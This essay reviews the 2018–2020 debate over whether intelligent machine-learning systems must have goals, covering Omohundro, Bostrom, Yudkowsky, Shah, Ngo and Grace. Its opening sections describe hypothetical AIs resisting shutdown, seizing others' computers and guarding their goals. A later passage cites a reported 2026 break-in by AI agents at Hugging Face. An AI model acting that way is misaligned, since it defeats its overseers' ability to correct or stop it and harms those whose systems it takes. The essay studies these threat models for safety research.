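# Rethinking goal-directedness for machine-learning systems, 2018 to 2020

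## The assumed final goal, and why machine learning put it in doubt

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system chooses its behaviour because of the outcomes that behaviour leads to. A general planning a campaign has a good deal of it, while a river has none, even though it reliably reaches the sea. The idea is central to AI safety, the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how to prevent it. This is because the best-known argument for expecting a catastrophe starts by assuming a machine that pursues a fixed goal without limit. Between 2018 and 2020 several AI safety researchers, above all Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo, re-examined that assumption. They asked what it would mean for a machine-learning system to have a goal, and whether being intelligent would be enough for it to have one.

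### The argument they inherited

Much of the older thinking goes back to a chess robot that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro described in a March 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). The robot's only goal is to play chess. It can't play once it is switched off, so a capable enough robot will resist being switched off. More computing power makes for better chess, so the robot will try to take over other machines, and its goal gives it no reason to care who owns them. It will also protect the goal itself, because a future version with different preferences might neglect chess. Nobody has to program the robot to defend itself or steal, because both behaviours follow from its goal and its ability to foresee consequences.

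Omohundro called these tendencies "basic AI drives" and expected them in almost every sufficiently powerful system, whatever it was built from. He thought the logic was very simple, and in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) he reported that his nine-year-old nephew could explain it to friends. He also reported that some adults at his lectures had stood up and screamed.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the argument more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He relied on a distinction between final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. Filing a tax return is one of his examples of an instrumental goal. Hardly anyone has a drive to do it, but it prevents trouble that would interfere with most other things a person wants.

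Bostrom then defended two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, so a machine far more intelligent than any human might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, which can serve silly goals as well as noble ones. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some instrumental goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His candidates were survival, keeping one's final goals intact, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

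Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, showed how little room for error this leaves. In a Stanford talk of 2016, whose abridged transcript is MIRI's *AI Alignment*, he borrowed the sorcerer's apprentice from the film *Fantasia*. The apprentice wants a broomstick to fill a cauldron, so he gives it a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome, higher for more preferred ones. Here the rule is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. An expected utility maximiser, the kind of agent Yudkowsky had in mind, multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for every available action, and takes the action with the highest total:

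expected utility of an action = Σ (probability of outcome, given the action) × (utility of outcome)

Because the rule scores a full cauldron as 1 and anything else as 0, the expected score is the probability that the cauldron ends up full, and that probability can always get a little closer to 1. So the broomstick has no reason to stop pouring, and it makes more broomsticks to continue the work in case somebody stops it. The apprentice also cared about many other things, such as keeping the workshop dry and not getting anyone killed, but his rule left them out. This omission did no harm while the broomstick could only fill the cauldron or leave it empty, but it became dangerous once the broomstick was capable enough to have other options.

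Bostrom had made a similar point, that a modest goal does not guarantee modest behaviour, using the example of an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, the agent could use spare resources to recount them repeatedly, and keep acquiring material for further checks as long as doing so carried no penalty and no other action had a higher expected utility.

Shah summarized this line of thought in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) as what he called the Misspecified Goal argument. According to this argument, very intelligent AI systems will be able to make long-term plans to achieve their goals, and if those goals are even slightly wrong, the systems will work against people. He told a commenter that the argument holds if an AI does have goals, but he had doubts about whether it would have them.

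In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah (2019) recalled that when he entered the field, he thought the whole problem was finding the right utility function. He attributed this to an assumption he found throughout the writing on AI risk, that any superintelligent agent must be maximising some utility function over the long-term future. Authors seldom stated this assumption but drew inferences that depended on it, which made it hard for readers to notice that there was anything to question.

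The complaint is fair, I think one has to say, only with some allowance for how careful Bostrom had been.

 

He wrote that the orthogonality thesis concerns what is logically possible, and does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. He made the survival argument depend on final goals that extend some way into the future. He allowed that an agent without cheap technology, or one among equally powerful rivals, might not find it worthwhile to accumulate resources. He also remarked that an agent may only count as having motivations if they are integrated with its decision-making, but did not develop the point. These qualifications concern which goal a system has and the circumstances it acts in, but he assumed throughout that it has a final goal of some kind.

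### What training does

The premise seems reasonable for a conventional chess program. A programmer writes down what counts as a good position and the program searches for moves that lead to one, so anyone can find out what it aims at by reading the code. But modern AI systems are mostly neural networks, which are very large calculations containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers. A training algorithm, not a programmer, sets those numbers in one of two basic ways.

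In supervised training, developers supply examples with the right answers, say a hundred thousand photographs labeled "cat" or "dog". The network predicts an answer, a program measures the error, and the training algorithm shifts each of the network's adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After enough repetitions, the predictions are good.

In reinforcement learning, the system acts and the developers' code scores the results, without giving the system the correct answers. This score is called the reward, and might be 1 for winning a video game and 0 for losing. The algorithm then adjusts the network to make the choices that tended to precede high reward more likely.

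The reward has a different role from the apprentice's utility function. The broomstick uses its utility function whenever it decides what to do, whereas the training code uses the reward to change the network. Once training is over, the developers can delete the code that computes the reward and the system will play exactly as before. The score alone doesn't show whether training has also given the network anything like a wish to win.

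Shah illustrates the gap with two tic-tac-toe players. One has the rules and uses minimax, a procedure that works through the possible continuations and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other has a giant lookup table with a move for every position. The table is a policy (a complete rule for what a system does in every situation) written out in full. Under the ordinary rules, the two play identically. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the minimax player still plays perfectly, but the table player keeps making the moves that used to win and loses to almost anyone.

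The difference lies in generalisation, meaning how a system behaves in situations it has not met before. For Shah, calling an agent goal-directed means predicting that in new situations it will do whatever best achieves the goal. The fear that an AI will resist shutdown is also a prediction about a new situation, the first time a human tries to turn it off.

Suppose both players had been trained by reinforcement learning under the ordinary rules. They would have received the same reward, because reward depends on the moves and their moves were the same. Feedback selects behaviour, and different internal mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. A real network is unlikely to be a pure table or a pure minimax search, which makes it even harder to predict from a good training record how it would behave under new rules.

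The older writers had possible replies. Omohundro said he did not care whether a system came from neural nets or genetic algorithms. He expected that a system whose goals were only implicit in its algorithm would work out what they were, so that its future versions could go on serving them. This reply assumes that the system has goals, as does his definition of an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal. Yudkowsky spoke of utility functions rather than reinforcement because he held that sufficiently advanced agents will behave as if they had utility functions, since agents with inconsistent preferences can lose money for certain (the coherence argument). Unlike Omohundro's definition, this argument gives a reason for the premise, and Shah devoted a separate post to it.

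### What a system is for, and what it wants

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) distinguished a system's design objective from the goals the system itself has, which gave the rest of the debate the vocabulary it needed. The design objective is whatever designers or a selection process shaped the system to do well at. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks.

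Ngo's example is insects, which sustain complicated societies because evolution gave them the right instincts. No single insect needs to understand what the society is or how its own work maintains it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this "competence without comprehension". Ngo applied the phrase to image classifiers and said it probably also fit the two most celebrated game-playing systems of the time: DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2. Both were designed to win, but it does not follow that either understood winning or chose its moves in order to win.

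The "probably" is right, since one would see strong play in either case. Shah offered a small piece of evidence about OpenAI Five. Anyone who knows that it learned by playing against itself can predict that it never met certain tricks, such as standing still to turn invisible, and will probably cope badly with them. Assuming only that it is trying to win gives no reason to expect this weakness. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems in Utrecht, raised a related objection to Omohundro's robot, arguing that a chess program's goal has meaning only inside the space of moves it searches, which does not include power cables. The objection is good against existing chess programs but weaker against the robot Omohundro was talking about, which models the room it sits in.

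Under Ngo's distinction, "we trained it to do X" no longer implies "it wants X, and will therefore want whatever helps with X". This does not make a system safe. A program selected for accumulating money on the stock market could be very good at it without wanting money or understanding what its trades do to society, and it might still end up with a great deal of influence. For systems that must handle many unfamiliar tasks, *AGI safety from first principles* recommends that developers treat the objective function, the formula that scores a system in training, as a tool for shaping the system's motivations and thinking rather than as a specification of what they want. The resulting motivations and thinking may not match the formula.

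Ngo found that early work on the danger from AI fitted modern machine learning poorly, and set out to rebuild the case for concern on premises he could defend one at a time. He argued that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, that these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, that their goals will conflict with human ones, and that they will gain control of humanity's future. He treated the claim about agents with large-scale goals as something to argue for rather than assume, and broke it down into six criteria that a system can meet to varying degrees.

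### The main texts

Most of the rethinking appeared as posts on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two linked websites where AI safety researchers publish their work and reply to each other, often within days. Shah was then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and he was still there in August 2019, when he gave the interview published as AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. His posts are part of *Value Learning*, a series on whether one could make AI safe by teaching it the correct utility function. In a reply to Shah, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) lists Ngo and Eric Drexler as having argued along similar lines to him.

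- December 2018 to January 2019: Shah's four posts, *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (3 December), *Will humans build goal-directed agents?* and *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (7 January).
- 2019: *Reframing Superintelligence*, by Drexler, at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He proposed that many separate AI services, each with a bounded task, could do the work people imagine for a single superintelligent agent.
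- 11 February 2019: Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*.
- June 2019: *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, among them Scott Garrabrant of MIRI. Its subject is the trained model that itself searches among options for those that score well on some objective.
- 28 September 2020: Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles*.
- 18 January 2021: *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness*, by Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman.

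## Whether intelligence alone gives a system goals

The premises of the coherence argument concern only what it takes to choose well, not how engineers train a machine or what they want from it. If the argument succeeds, it therefore applies to every kind of advanced AI. That is why Yudkowsky could discuss utility functions without first asking where a system's goals would come from.

### The circular trader

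Suppose a trader prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the better fruit. The trader starts with an apple and pays a penny to swap it for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for the original apple. The trader now has the same apple and three cents less. Because the trader's preferences have not changed, the cycle can repeat, and a hundred rounds would cost three dollars.

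Philosophers call this a money pump. The trader is following a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy never does worse and is certain to do better in at least one situation. Here, that other strategy is to keep the apple. The pennies can stand for anything an agent values, including a machine's time or electricity.

The best-known mathematical result behind the argument is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability and the probabilities add up to 1. The theorem has four axioms:

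- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The fruit trader breaks this axiom.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then mixing each of them in the same proportion with a third lottery leaves the mixture containing A better.

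If an agent's preferences obey all four, there is a utility function u such that the agent prefers lottery p to lottery q exactly when

Σ pᵢ × u(outcome i) > Σ qᵢ × u(outcome i)

A reformed trader ranks apples above bananas and bananas above cherries. We can set u(apple), the utility of an apple, at 1 and u(cherry) at 0. If the trader thinks a guaranteed banana is exactly as good as a 60% chance of an apple and a 40% chance of a cherry, then u(banana) is 0.6. These utilities also determine the trader's further choices. For example, a coin toss between an apple and a cherry has an expected utility of 0.5, so the trader must prefer the banana.

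Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to AI by arguing that sufficiently strong and general optimisation should remove any behaviour dominated by an alternative that takes little computation to find, so people should not be able to predict any particular coherence failure in the resulting agent. Shah restated this case in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) before disputing it. If people could see that a superintelligent agent was open to a money pump, the agent could see it too, and would change its behaviour. It might leave some failures that were not worth fixing, but people would not notice any they could exploit. A superintelligence should therefore look to people like an expected utility maximiser, which is what the broomstick in Yudkowsky's talk was.

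Much research strategy seemed to depend on this question. Shah later explained in a discussion with other researchers that if mathematics fixed everything about a superintelligent agent except its utility function, safety researchers could discard every approach except those that worked by changing the utility function.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who took part in many of these debates, pointed out that Yudkowsky's claim covered only "sufficiently optimised" agents. He also noted that Yudkowsky had allowed for powerful agents that did not meet this condition, such as a fixed algorithm running on enormous computing power and somehow kept from improving itself. Yudkowsky had put the probability at 75% that an agent powerful enough to matter for humanity's survival would have been under strong, general optimisation pressure.

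### A utility function for a twitching robot

Shah distinguished the claim that intelligence implies goals from the claim that people are likely to build machines with goals, and he disputed only the first. He granted that a superintelligence would look like an expected utility maximiser, but objected that everything else does too.

Take any agent and suppose that its whole policy is known, so that one can look up what it does after every history h, meaning the full record of observations and actions so far. Now define a utility function over pairs of histories and actions:

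U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The agent scores 1 at every step. Nothing can score more than 1 at any step, so the agent maximises U.

A robot with a random number generator wired to its motor shows how this works. It twitches twice, each time left (L) or right (R), so it could do LL, LR, RL or RR. Suppose the random numbers have produced a policy of twitching left first, then right if the first twitch was left, or left if the first twitch was right.

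| Twitches | Score at step 1 | Score at step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, R | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| L, L | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| R, L | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| R, R | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot twitches left and then right, which earns the highest possible total. If the generator had produced left and then left, U would have had its ones in other places, and that sequence would have scored 2. The policy always earns the highest total because we write U after looking at the policy. This holds even under uncertainty about the surroundings, because the robot scores 1 at each step however the world responds, so its expected total is also the highest possible.

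Shah acknowledged that the construction was not new, and a commenter who had worked on the earlier paper he cited added a correction. Suppose the policy calls for a right twitch at step 2, which snaps the robot's arm and ends the run, while a left twitch would let it go on for eight more steps. Obeying the policy earns 2. Departing from it once and then obeying it earns 1 + 0 + 8 = 9, so the policy no longer maximises U. Scoring every step after the first departure as 0 fixes this, because the disobedient robot then earns only 1. Shah had assumed a run that never ends, where either version of U works.

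Another commenter worried that a twitching robot could still be dangerous, since it might gather resources to avoid breaking down and losing the ability to twitch. Shah agreed that a superintelligent machine trying to maximise its twitching would be a threat. But a motor driven by random numbers is not trying to maximise anything. If it breaks, the construction produces a utility function that gives a score of 1 to breaking at that exact moment. The function describes the robot's behaviour perfectly but does not cause it.

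Besides the robot, Shah described an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with the letter A, and an agent whose action after each history someone has drawn at random in advance. Nobody can run a money pump on any of the three, and it is hard to say what exploiting them would mean, since they don't seem to want anything. They could still be intelligent in principle. One of them might contain a component that predicts the future very accurately but has no connection to the part that selects actions. Shah wholeheartedly agreed that nobody would build such an agent, but that is a fact about people, or about the processes that produce agents, and it does not follow from the agent's intelligence.

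Shah later said the theorem is useful as a compact way to describe a procedure for choosing. A procedure for choosing between pairs of N outcomes might need a separate entry for each of the N(N − 1)/2 pairs, or 45 entries for ten outcomes. If its choices are transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes is enough. Adding lotteries over these outcomes makes the number of options infinite, but an agent that obeys the axioms still needs only ten numbers, one for each outcome. The argument for AI risk depends on which outcomes a machine ranks highest, and the axioms don't determine this because they allow any numbers.

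He also asked readers to imagine a deterministic universe that an AI can predict perfectly. The case for worrying about AI should still hold there. But without uncertainty, the axioms about lotteries don't apply, which leaves only transitivity, the rule that a system that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. It would be odd if that rule alone implied the end of humanity.

The same reasoning weakens the claim that a slightly wrong utility function leads to disaster. For example, a function might score acceptable histories 1 and all others 0, but mistakenly give a 1 to a history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe. That function is slightly wrong, but the error could lead only to a stubbed toe. An error could be catastrophic if it concerned something much broader, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality, but only a small, special class of functions has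 errors of that kind. Shah therefore preferred to say that a slightly wrong *goal* can be catastrophic. He expected that a machine with an explicitly written utility function would usually be goal-directed, because anything people can write down has to be fairly simple.

### Snapshots and histories

One objection is that the construction lets the robot care about its own movements, while ordinary goals concern how the world turns out. A stricter definition could require a utility function over world states, which are snapshots of the world at a single moment, with no log of the agent's actions. Having an apple and three cents less is then a worse state than the one the fruit trader started in, and the trader cannot justify the trades by saying it valued making them.

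When a commenter proposed assuming that an AI has preferences over states of the world, Shah answered that the theorem does not require this. It takes a set of outcomes as given, and an outcome can be a snapshot of the universe or its entire history. He wanted a reason to think an AI would have preferences over states before assuming that it did. He thought such reasons existed, for instance that people will want goal-directed agents. But a reason of this kind would already explain why the system has goals, so the coherence argument would not be needed to explain it.

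In his February 2019 post on coherence in the real world, Ngo pointed out a mismatch between the theorem and Yudkowsky's prediction. The theorem covers preferences at a single moment, over hypothetical choices between lotteries with known probabilities. Yudkowsky was predicting what people would observe over time in agents with imperfect information. Applying coherence to that setting requires defining it, and Ngo examined two definitions.

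He used a standard model, the Markov decision process, in which an agent in some state takes an action that leads, perhaps with an element of chance, to another state. In the definition based on states, the agent wants to spend its time in states it likes, whatever came before. Each state carries a reward, and

value of an action = expected (reward from the next state + value of the best action available there)

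Under one definition, an agent is coherent if some assignment of rewards makes every action it has been observed to take the most valuable one available. Under the definition based on trajectories, the agent has preferences among complete sequences of states and actions, and it is coherent if some consistent set of those preferences fits its choices.

Ngo compared preferences over states with preferences over trajectories using a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If only states matter, the traveller has paid $150 to end up in the same place, which is the kind of incoherence Yudkowsky had in mind. But the traveller may have preferences over trajectories and like going round in circles. Grace gives a more familiar example, in which an airline boasts of money-pumping a customer who flew to Paris and then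 home.

Defining goals as preferences over trajectories is too permissive, since some preference always makes the sequence that actually occurred the best one possible. Preferences over states, however, exclude goals that people can have. A writer may want to write a book that at least one person reads in every year of the next thousand, and there may be no single state with enough information to settle whether that has happened. Shah gave Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a great song in its entirety and would not be satisfied by playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. Many people also care about keeping promises or acting rightly, which concerns how a result comes about.

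Even the strict definition excludes very little. An agent indifferent between all states can do anything without choosing badly. An observer can explain a strange choice by supposing that the agent had strange beliefs. A person also never returns to exactly the same state, because they are older and remember what happened in between. Someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts it a second later therefore need not be inconsistent in the strict sense, although most people would say they are. Accepting the second offer leads to a different state, one with an ice cream and the memory of having refused it, and no axiom forbids an agent from caring a great deal about that difference.

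Some of these problems have fixes. A commenter noted that if reward functions are drawn at random from any continuous distribution, the chance of a tie for the best trajectory is zero, which makes it less arbitrary to ignore indifference. Ngo objected that the fixes, taken together, depend on which features of the world people consider important and which beliefs they consider reasonable, and the theorem addresses neither. He proposed using Shah's openly subjective notion of goal-directedness to predict behaviour instead of formal coherence.

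Dai offered the best repair, which was to group together all trajectories that no optimisation process in the world is likely to tell apart, and to define the agent's preferences over the groups. No such process is likely to distinguish one random pattern of robot twitching from another, so both patterns fall into the same group, and no utility function can single out the robot's own. Twitching then no longer counts as maximisation by default, and the prediction has content again because it rules out some behaviour. Ngo replied that coherence adds little to an argument that already relies on facts about which goals to expect. He seems to be right about where the content comes from, since the grouping rules out the robot and depends on what the processes that shape agents happen to select for.

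### What counts as having a goal

Shah had no formal definition to replace the theorem. He had only the test from *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, which is whether assuming that a system has a goal helps predict what it will do in new situations. His example of two tic-tac-toe players shows how passing this test differs from maximising a utility function.

The player with the lookup table maximises its own U(h, a) under both the ordinary and the reversed rules, and gets the maximum score even for a move that loses. Describing it as "trying" to follow its table doesn't help anyone predict a move without looking the move up. By contrast, someone who has never seen the minimax player face the reversed rules can predict what it will do by assuming that it is "trying to win". Shah wanted "human well-being" to count as a goal and "follow this particular policy" not to count, but he admitted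 that he did not know how to draw the line in theory. Whether an agent searches for the best action does not determine whether it has a goal, since the agent that picks actions beginning with A might conduct a search, and many people pursue goals although, in his view, the brain has no built-in goal for choosing actions.

A commenter argued that filling in the table had itself required goal-directed behaviour. Shah agreed that some goal or specification picks out the behaviour people want from all the possible behaviours, but said it need not be inside the AI or long-term. The philosopher Nicholas Shea makes a similar distinction in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (2026). He holds that organisms and AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, both have purposes, but that the purposes of AI agents currently come from outside, whereas living things have their own. He does not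 think that only living things can have their own purposes, and he sees tiny hints that AI systems could move towards having them too. If he is right, impressive performance is a poor guide to whether a purpose belongs to the system itself.

A year after Shah's post, Ronny Fernandez tried to reconnect utility maximisation with goals. He granted that every system maximises some utility function, and asked when it is a good idea to model a system that way. A short program can predict the twitching robot by printing "twitch" repeatedly. Another program could model the whole world, work out the consequences of every possible twitch, and choose the one that best serves a utility function favouring whatever the robot actually does, but it would be much longer and predict no better. Modelling a chess program as a maximiser does help, since most people will predict its moves better by asking what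 they would play if they wanted to win than by working through the code by hand. Fernandez suggested that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it models it as an expected utility maximiser. The choice of programming language changes the lengths by no more than a fixed amount.

This handles the robot well. Shah thought it resembled an idea in his earlier post, but that as an argument for risk it would also apply to harmless systems. Some of his relatives had no better model of a laptop than that it was pursuing a goal, yet they had no reason to fear that laptops would take over the world. Another comment replied that danger grows with the optimising power of the best model. A mouse is also an agent, but a weak one.

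Shah's laptop example counts more against Fernandez's looser test, on which a system seems goal-directed *to you* if treating it that way is your best way to predict it. That test depends on how much the observer knows, while the length of the shortest program does not. But neither test shows that intelligent systems will pass it. To show that, the argument needed Fernandez's reasons for thinking that people would do best to model most systems more intelligent than themselves as something close to expected utility maximisers, which Fernandez left for another post.

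### Whether anyone had made the mistake

Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the field, agreed with Shah about the mathematics and doubted that he had the right target. In a review of his post, Kosoy took Yudkowsky to mean that *if* an agent is goal-directed, it must be an expected utility maximiser, and that this is therefore the correct mathematical model for such agents. Kosoy added that even this claim is empty without further constraints, and thought the proper lesson was to look for better assumptions from which to study goals. (Kosoy also doubted that systems without goals could compete with systems that have them, which is a separate dispute.)

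The texts give Kosoy some support. In his 2019 exposition of the argument, Yudkowsky said that pure logic can't prove that all apples have the same utility, since a person may prefer some apples to others. The mathematics applies once the person has stated their preferences. Shah himself noticed that one of Yudkowsky's talks describes the AI as programmed to have "objects of concern", and this is where the argument assumes a goal.

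Shah answered that people's intentions hardly mattered, because readers came away believing the theorem showed that advanced AI would have goals. He had heard this argument fairly often, and said the post would have been very useful to him two years earlier. He did not claim to have shown that AI was safe or even that it would lack goals, and he thought people were likely to build goals in. He thought a reviewer was exactly right that the post constrained which arguments for worrying about goals are valid. A similar exchange followed *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022), which is sceptical of Yudkowsky's forecasts and used the coherence arguments against him. After comments from Shah and another reader, its author acknowledged a more favourable reading and said the passage should have further caveats or be removed.

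*There are no coherence theorems* (2023) disputes the claim Kosoy credited to Yudkowsky. It argues that no theorem shows that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility, although people in AI safety often cite theorems as showing this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent can be represented this way if its preferences obey certain axioms, but not that an agent that violates them will lose out. That further claim is doubtful for the completeness axiom.

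Suppose an agent prefers a holiday in Rome to the same holiday with a worse hotel, but has no preference between either holiday and a new bicycle. It might swap the better holiday for the bicycle and then the bicycle for the worse holiday, ending up with something it likes less than what it had. It can avoid this by never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up the better holiday, it refuses the worse one, so it avoids the loss without having to complete its preferences.

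Defenders of the coherence argument were not persuaded. A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* called the title plainly wrong, since the theorems it cites are real and concern a kind of coherence, and considered completeness a reasonable assumption. Another objected that the protective rule looks like a patch, and that sufficiently smart AIs built by modern methods would still very probably have coherent preferences in most of the ways that matter. That may well be so, but it is a forecast about modern methods and cannot be derived from a theorem.

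### A push toward goals

Shah had shown that coherence does not logically rule out any behaviour. Grace thought the question should instead be which behaviours coherence makes more likely. Whether a system is coherent also depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, so an onlooker cannot show that it is coherent just by making sense of its behaviour.

She imagines two couples, each sitting in a parked car. One couple is enjoying the afternoon. The other couple is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from outside, but the quarrelling couple will probably settle the matter eventually and drive off. Similarly, a machine whose internal preferences conflict may have a reason to change, even if some utility function fits everything it has done so far.

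Her other example is an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for limiting the owner to evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for a membership that includes classes they can't attend. Some utility function would make this sequence ideal. But if the assistant simply prefers its owner to have a membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs those preferences inconsistently from one decision to the next, it is giving money away by its own standards. It might correct itself, its makers might correct it, or a more consistent rival might replace it.

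Grace expected such corrections to make a system more goal-directed. If it sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen, it will more likely settle on about twelve than come to value one exact sequence of trades. It will then waste less and push the world more steadily in one direction. Similarly, a company that rotates between three chief executives with different plans tends to get less done than it would under any one of them.

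She wrote that this doesn't imply advanced AI will tend to be goal-directed, because nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Humans have been under that pressure for hundreds of thousands of years and still give inconsistent answers to the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people's answers fit no utility function. It also isn't obvious that an incoherent creature's own preferences give it a reason to change. The fruit trader thinks each swap is worth more than a penny, and could regard three cents as a fair price for three improvements. The argument may not apply at all to a system that has nothing like preferences.

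Grace and Shah disagreed mostly about that last qualification. Shah told her that her argument works if one assumes an agent cares about fairly simple things, but that this assumption already brings in goal-directedness. He was disputing the step from "intelligent" to "cares about something", and he thought it questionable whether one could accurately describe GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as caring about anything. Grace then distinguished having goals weakly from having them strongly, and placed the push between the two. She thought it probably does not exist for a system with no goals at all, and she could not say how quickly it grows beyond that point. Shah agreed that this was basically right.

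A commenter made a harder objection, that Grace had not explained what an internal preference is. Her attempt in a footnote defined it as a tendency to produce certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which only describes behaviour. The commenter compared utility to health points in video games. One can prove theorems about health points within the game, and real people do die of too much damage, but a doctor trying to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would not get far. Someone replied that a points system might still help greatly in deciding which patients to treat first. The commenter agreed, but maintained the objection for anyone who designs or explains the mechanism itself. After this exchange, Grace's argument can still be used to form rough expectations about systems that already have goals, much as economists use utilities.

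### The training argument

The belief that superintelligence will have goals persisted after the dispute over the theorem. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI risk that Yudkowsky co-wrote, lists among its main points that artificial superintelligence is very likely to show goal-oriented behaviour. One argument for this belief appeals to training rather than to intelligence alone. In a debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky described a system that trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. Training that penalises the lost apple will tend to make the separate decisions consistent with each other, even if no part of the system enforces overall consistency.

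In 2026 a commenter on Shah's original post made a similar argument about the fruit trader. The commenter argued that almost any reinforcement learning environment that bases rewards on later outcomes will penalise strategies that go round in circles, and that natural selection does much the same to animals. An AI could in theory have an unlimited preference for histories full of circular trades, but training would eliminate it. The commenter's example was the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents with arbitrary preferences about each local decision, the commenter argued, would have been too disorganised to carry it out. To the commenter, Shah's objection therefore seemed to have missed the original argument altogether.

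The respondent divided the argument into two parts. The first gives a reason why the agent cares about outcomes, and the second argues that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will seek power and resist interference. Shah had pointed out that the first part was missing. Training can supply it, and the respondent thought this perfectly valid, especially now that developers often reward models based on automatic checks of whether their answers are right. The respondent expected powerful AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But this is an expectation about how people will build them, and no theorem rules out the alternatives. The respondent thought this gap quite important for safety research.

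Someone else in the discussion argued that the title of Shah's post was false and had misled many people, since systems are currently trained to do something close to maximising reward. The reply was that coherence does imply goal-directedness if "coherent" is redefined to mean "effective at bringing about future outcomes", but only because that definition already includes goal-directedness.

Shah had moved closer to the training argument years earlier. He told Kosoy that when he wrote his posts, he had not expected reinforcement learning with large neural networks to lead to general intelligence, but that he had since come to think this was more likely. He therefore thought powerful systems were more likely to be goal-directed, though he did not think it was clear that reinforcement learning produces goal-directed systems.

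His caution seems reasonable, because training removes only the waste that somebody measures. A model that isn't penalised for extra steps can take needless ones and still get full marks for a right answer. If the grader scores the procedure as well as the result, training rewards certain histories, and so encourages the sort of preference the commenter expected it to eliminate. A network that has stopped making circular trades may have acquired a stable ranking of outcomes, or it may only have learned to refuse the trades it was penalised for.

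## Ngo's six graded criteria

Neither training nor a theorem guarantees that an intelligent system will have goals, so researchers needed a way to describe what having goals would involve. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo proposed six criteria, each an ability. He would call a system a goal-directed agent if it scored high on most of them.

Ngo had first considered three existing accounts. Utility maximisation was too broad to be useful, as Shah had argued. Dennett's intentional stance, which predicts a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires, only works for someone who already knows roughly which goals the system is likely to have. Hubinger and his co-authors define an optimiser by an objective "explicitly represented" inside it, and Ngo wondered what, if anything, a human brain explicitly represents.

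Ngo also wanted his definition to cover agents that fail to reach their goals. A beginner who blunders into checkmate was still trying to win, but this is hard to tell from the moves alone. He therefore defined goal-directedness by the kind of thinking that produces behaviour.

### The six abilities

Ngo defined self-awareness as a system's understanding that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. The definition doesn't mention consciousness. Ngo imagined an AGI that lacks self-awareness because it learns from abstract, third-person data and builds a very sophisticated model of the world that leaves out itself and its outputs. He thought an advanced language model or physics model might be like this. Such a system could forecast storms accurately without accounting for the ships that change course because of its forecasts.

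One reader who commented on Ngo's work passage by passage thought some kinds of training would make this gap hard to preserve. A robot's body is present in every scene the robot learns from and usually matters to what it is doing, so modeling it helps the robot. A system that learns by running experiments also has to deal with the consequences of its own outputs.

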